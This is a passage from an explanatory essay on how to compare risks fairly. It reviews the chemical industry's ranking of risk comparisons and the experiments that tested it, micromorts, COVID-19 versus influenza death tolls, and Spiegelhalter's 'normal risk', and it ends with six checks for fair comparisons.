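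Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied by comparing individual states. Driving had increased most in states close to New York and in those with many highways and cars, and deaths had risen more where driving had increased more. This is good evidence that extra driving caused some of the deaths, but it does not show why people drove. Flying had become more frightening, but new security checks had also made it slower, and someone who drove to avoid a two-hour queue would be counted in the same excess.

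## What makes a comparison of risks fair?

Because framing can change how dangerous something seems, people who have to explain risks have long wanted rules for comparing them. Some rules cover which comparisons an audience will accept and others cover whether two numbers are comparable at all, and a comparison can satisfy one kind without satisfying the other.

### A ranking for plant managers

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association published *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), a manual for managers who had to explain a plant's emissions to its neighbours. Its section *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks, starting with those a sceptical community is most likely to accept. The examples use an invented pollutant, "air toxic X".

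| Rank | What the risk is compared with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, an official standard, or another estimate | 40% lower than before the plant installed scrubbers |
| 2 | The risk of not acting, another solution, or the same risk elsewhere | A fifth as serious as in Denver |
| 3 | The peak risk, or all sources of the same harm | Raises a town's yearly lung cancers from 500 to 500.15 |
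| 4 | Costs, benefits, or another cause of the same disease | Far less lung cancer than natural radon causes |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Safer than driving to this meeting |

A smaller risk is not necessarily more acceptable, and people who drive can still object to the plant, though the driving example seems to imply otherwise. The manual lists other things people care about, starting with a danger's potential for catastrophe, then dread and whether they chose the risk. By the manual's ranking, comparing terrorism with lawnmowers belongs at the bottom.

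The manual's ranking predicts which comparisons people will accept, and it is based on experience rather than experiments. A comparison can rank high and still be uninformative, because an official standard may be too lax and a plant may still be dangerous after a 40% reduction.

Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested the manual's ranking of risk comparisons in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* They asked four diverse groups to judge 14 of the manual's own example statements, and found no correlation between the groups' judgments and the predicted ranks. Slovic and Covello, who had helped write the manual, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They were especially surprised that people had rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well. They suggested that the setting people were asked to imagine was too calm, and that the statement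 comparing unrelated risks had done well because it was offered only to give perspective, not to show that the risk was acceptable.

In *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, Johnson (2003) tested the first explanation. He asked more than 200 New Jersey residents to judge the statements and added a scenario with a local conflict and a manager the townspeople did not know. The ranking failed again in both scenarios. People's preferences also varied so much that no single ranking could have suited them all.

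Murakami, Nakatani and Oki (2016) ran a much larger test after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides*, they gave each of 9,249 people in Japan one of fifteen descriptions of the radioactive caesium in their diet. One gave only the radiation dose, and others added a comparison, such as the legal limit for food (rank 1) or the cancer risk from smoking (rank 5). The smoking comparison did not make people distrust the information.

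Each of the other fourteen descriptions roughly doubled or tripled the odds that people said they understood the risk, compared with the dose alone. Only one, which gave the cancer risk from the diet together with the smoking comparison, clearly improved their answers to a factual question about how the risk compared with that of dying in traffic. It raised the odds of a correct answer by 55% (interval 18% to 103%). People can therefore feel better informed without being so. However, the correct answer, about a thousandth, was also the lowest one offered, so a description could have improved the scores merely by making the risk look small.

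In a 2001 note, Sandman accepts that research has not confirmed all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stands by its warning about the worst comparisons. The experiments are good evidence against the ranking as a whole but weaker evidence about his warning, because nobody in them was at a real meeting with a company they distrusted.

### An asbestos trial

Slovic and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 117 people acted as jurors in a case against a company accused of endangering a school with asbestos insulation. All the jurors read that three years at the school gave a student a 0.23 in a million lifetime risk of death. A second group also saw a table of larger risks, from peanut butter to smoking, with an expert's assurance that he would not worry about the asbestos risk. A third group saw all of this and a second expert's criticism of the comparison.

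| Information | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Figure and comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Figure, comparisons and criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made the risk seem smaller, and the criticism cancelled this effect. With so few jurors, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Johnson (2002) repeated the trial in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* and found a similar but much weaker pattern. People's earlier beliefs about risk mattered more than either the table or the criticism. When the company's expert dismissed the likely objections in advance, the criticism seemed to lose its effect.

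The second expert argued that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, and that the children had not chosen theirs. He missed the simpler problem that the table mixes time spans. It gives 170 deaths per million for drinking a diet soda every day for a lifetime, about 740 times the figure for the school, which covers only three years. Spread over seventy years, the soda risk is 2.4 per million a year, against 0.077 for the school, so the ratio falls to about 32. Parents may reasonably care about the total for three years, but readers need to know which comparison they are looking at.

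### Micromorts

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the jurors' table was already in micromorts. The average for a population is the number of deaths divided by the number of people, multiplied by a million. France's 651,000 deaths among 69.1 million people come to about 9,400 micromorts a year, or 26 a day. The heat wave of June 2026 added 86 micromorts per person in mainland France, a little more than three days of ordinary risk.

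The micromort is convenient because it gives every risk the same denominator, but it describes one person's chance of dying and leaves out how many people would die together. Suppose a million people each face one micromort from separate accidents. On average one of them will die, and the chance of more than ten deaths is about one in 100 million. If they instead face a one-in-a-million chance of a bomb that would kill them all, the risk to each person and the expected number of deaths are the same, but the worst case is a million deaths. A traveller choosing between two cities could treat these risks as equal, but a government could not, especially if the danger is fat-tailed and the probability is itself a guess.

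Micromorts also leave out the danger that an infected person poses to others, and they count deaths at all ages equally. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) notes that the same added risk means something very different for a nine-year-old and a ninety-year-old, because their normal risks differ so much.

### Counted COVID-19 deaths and modelled flu deaths

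Faust and del Rio argued in *Assessment of Deaths From COVID-19 and From Seasonal Influenza* (2020) that the US death tolls being compared for the two diseases were not comparable, because the COVID-19 toll was a count of reported deaths and the influenza toll was a CDC estimate. By early May 2020, about 65,000 Americans were reported to have died of COVID-19, which was similar to the estimated toll of a bad influenza season. But the CDC's influenza estimates were on average nearly six times the number of influenza deaths actually counted.

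| Comparison | COVID-19 deaths | Influenza deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted COVID-19, modelled influenza season | 60,000 | 23,000 to 61,000 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Both counted, whole season | 60,000 | 3,448 to 15,620 | 3.8 to 17 |
| Both counted, worst week | 15,455 | 351 to 1,626 | 9.5 to 44 |

Faust and del Rio give the ratios in the first and last rows, with an average of 20.5 for the worst week. The middle row, calculated from their figures, shows that they changed two things at once. Counting both diseases the same way multiplies the ratio by roughly four to seven, and comparing single weeks instead of totals multiplies it by another 2.5. Comparing weeks is a good way to judge the strain on hospitals, which had made the supposed equivalence so hard to believe, but it doesn't compare total deaths over a season.

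Two counts can also miss different shares of the deaths. American doctors had to report COVID-19 deaths to the health authorities but not adult influenza deaths. If the CDC was right that only about one influenza death in six was counted, and the COVID-19 count was complete, the average ratio of 20.5 would fall to about 3.4. The ratio would be higher than that if the COVID-19 count also missed deaths, as it probably did when tests were scarce. Faust and del Rio conclude that the influenza estimates were much too high, the COVID-19 count was much too low, or both. They expected a later study of excess deaths to give a fuller answer.

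Their paper also shows why the populations must match. On the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, 13 of 712 infected people died, or 1.8%, which is eighteen times the 0.1% often quoted for seasonal influenza. But cruise passengers are older than the general population, and adjusting for age lowers the rate to about 0.5%, or five times the influenza figure.

### A year's worth of normal risk

In March 2020 the statistician David Spiegelhalter compared the risk of dying from COVID-19 once infected with the risk of dying from any cause in a normal year, and found them similar at most ages. As a check, he took a forecast that an unchecked epidemic would infect 80% of people in Britain and kill 510,000. If everyone caught the virus, 510,000 ÷ 0.8 = 637,500 people would die, close to the 616,000 who die in an ordinary year.

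Some readers of *How much ‘normal’ risk does Covid represent?* (Spiegelhalter, 2020) concluded that the virus added nothing to their normal risk. The comparison shows how large the risk from infection is, but not whether it adds to the normal risk or replaces it. The article also began with a BBC report on whether many of the victims would have died anyway, which made it easier to assume that the risk from infection replaced the normal risk. On 2 May, Spiegelhalter added a note explaining that infection roughly doubles a person's risk of dying that year.

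He gave the calculation in the BMJ that September. Spiegelhalter (2020), in *Use of “normal” risk to improve understanding of dangers of covid-19*, supposes that the virus and all other causes each carry a risk *p*, and that the two are independent. The chance of dying from one or the other is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*².

If *p* is 1%, the total is 1.99%, almost exactly double. If *p* is 60%, the total is 84%, because nobody can die twice.

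The risks are not independent, because the virus is more likely to kill people who are already frail. The English study of lost life described earlier estimated that 23.5% of the victims aged 65 and over would otherwise have died within a year. With that much overlap, a normal risk of 1% would rise to about 1.77%. The total would stay at 1% only if every victim would otherwise have died within the year.

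For the first wave, Spiegelhalter expressed the added risk as extra days of normal risk. Between 7 March and 26 June 2020, 7,319 people aged 65 to 74 in England and Wales died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, equal to 28% of the deaths normal for that age group in 112 days. The average person of that age therefore faced about 31 extra days of normal risk. This wording makes it much harder to mistake the added risk for a replacement of the normal risk. The figure covers everyone of that age, while the March comparison covered only those who caught the virus.

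The average risk for the whole population would have been a poor guide to most people's own risk. It was 839 micromorts over those sixteen weeks, compared with 0.4 for children aged 5 to 14 and about 20,400 for people aged 90 and over. Averages also mislead within an age group. If 100 of 1,000 people have a 10% risk because they are ill and the other 900 have a 0.5% risk, the average is 1.45%, nearly three times the risk of a healthy person.

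Spiegelhalter wanted careful evaluation before anyone used normal risk in a tool for the public. Sundar (2020), an oncologist, replied in *“Normal” risk and dangers of covid-19* that people are more attuned to anecdotes than to rates. Freeman and colleagues found in interviews that seven of eight people thought a comparison with influenza was useful, while five of six found the risk of accidental injury irrelevant. The samples are very small, but these results fit the manual's warning about unrelated risks better than the earlier experiments do.

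### Six checks

These cases, together with the earlier ones, suggest six checks for any comparison of risks.

| Check | What can go wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same population | Comparing cruise passengers with the general public | Logic; experiments on denominators |
| Same time span | Comparing three years at school with a lifetime of diet soda | Logic; experiments on time spans |
| Same way of counting | Comparing counted COVID-19 deaths with modelled influenza deaths | Logic |
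| Added or total risk stated | Reading "a year's normal risk" as no extra risk | Logic; a known misreading, but no experiment |
| Range given as well as average | Giving a child and a ninety-year-old the same figure | Logic |
| Start date justified | Counting terrorism deaths from the day after September 11 | Logic |

The experiments show that readers respond to denominators and time spans, so readers are unlikely to correct a mismatch themselves. The experiments do not show that a comparison which passes all six checks leaves people better informed. The other four checks don't need experimental support, since a counted death toll and a modelled one measure different things however readers interpret them. Sometimes a mismatch is unavoidable. Nobody can count the victims of a danger that has never occurred, so any comparison with road deaths must set a modelled toll against a counted one,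 and the writer should say so.

Recent medical guidance is mostly about presentation. KevinMD's *How to better communicate medical numbers* (2025) quotes a paper in the medical journal JAMA that advises doctors to use numbers instead of words such as "rare", and to keep denominators consistent. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 100 studies of how format affects the way people compare probabilities. Another JAMA paper, by Ellen Peters and Nadine Jennings, recommends putting an unfamiliar medical number beside one that patients can relate to, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Using numerical comparisons to help patients make choices* (2026). The choice of that second number is therefore important.

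### Is any comparison neutral?

The comparison chosen for a risk affects how people judge it. The same risk can look negligible beside smoking and alarming beside a lightning strike, so even an accurate comparison can suggest what people ought to accept. Freeman and colleagues write that choosing context that informs without persuading is "hard, if not impossible".

Murakami and colleagues agree that no presentation is neutral, but point out that leaving out comparisons isn't neutral either. In their study, people who saw only the radiation dose were more likely to overestimate the risk than those who also saw the cancer and smoking figures. The mock jurors who saw only the figure of 0.23 in a million gave it a middling rating, and more than half of them found the company guilty.

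Another reply is to give several comparisons. Freeman (2020), in *The strange world of risk perception, and communicating risks*, likens a risk to a colour that looks different against different backgrounds, and advises showing it against many. This helps only if the backgrounds differ. The jurors' table compared the asbestos risk with five others, all of them larger.

One useful test, from Sandman's (1993) checklist *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, is whether any of the comparisons are with smaller risks. The jurors could have read that a year at the school was three times as dangerous as a year's exposure to terrorism in the United States, at the average rate for 2002 to 2016. That comparison would fail two of the six checks, because it compares a modelled risk with counted deaths and its period starts just after the worst year, 2001. But if the company objected on those grounds, it would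 also have to explain why its own table compared a modelled three-year risk with the risk from a lifetime of drinking diet soda.
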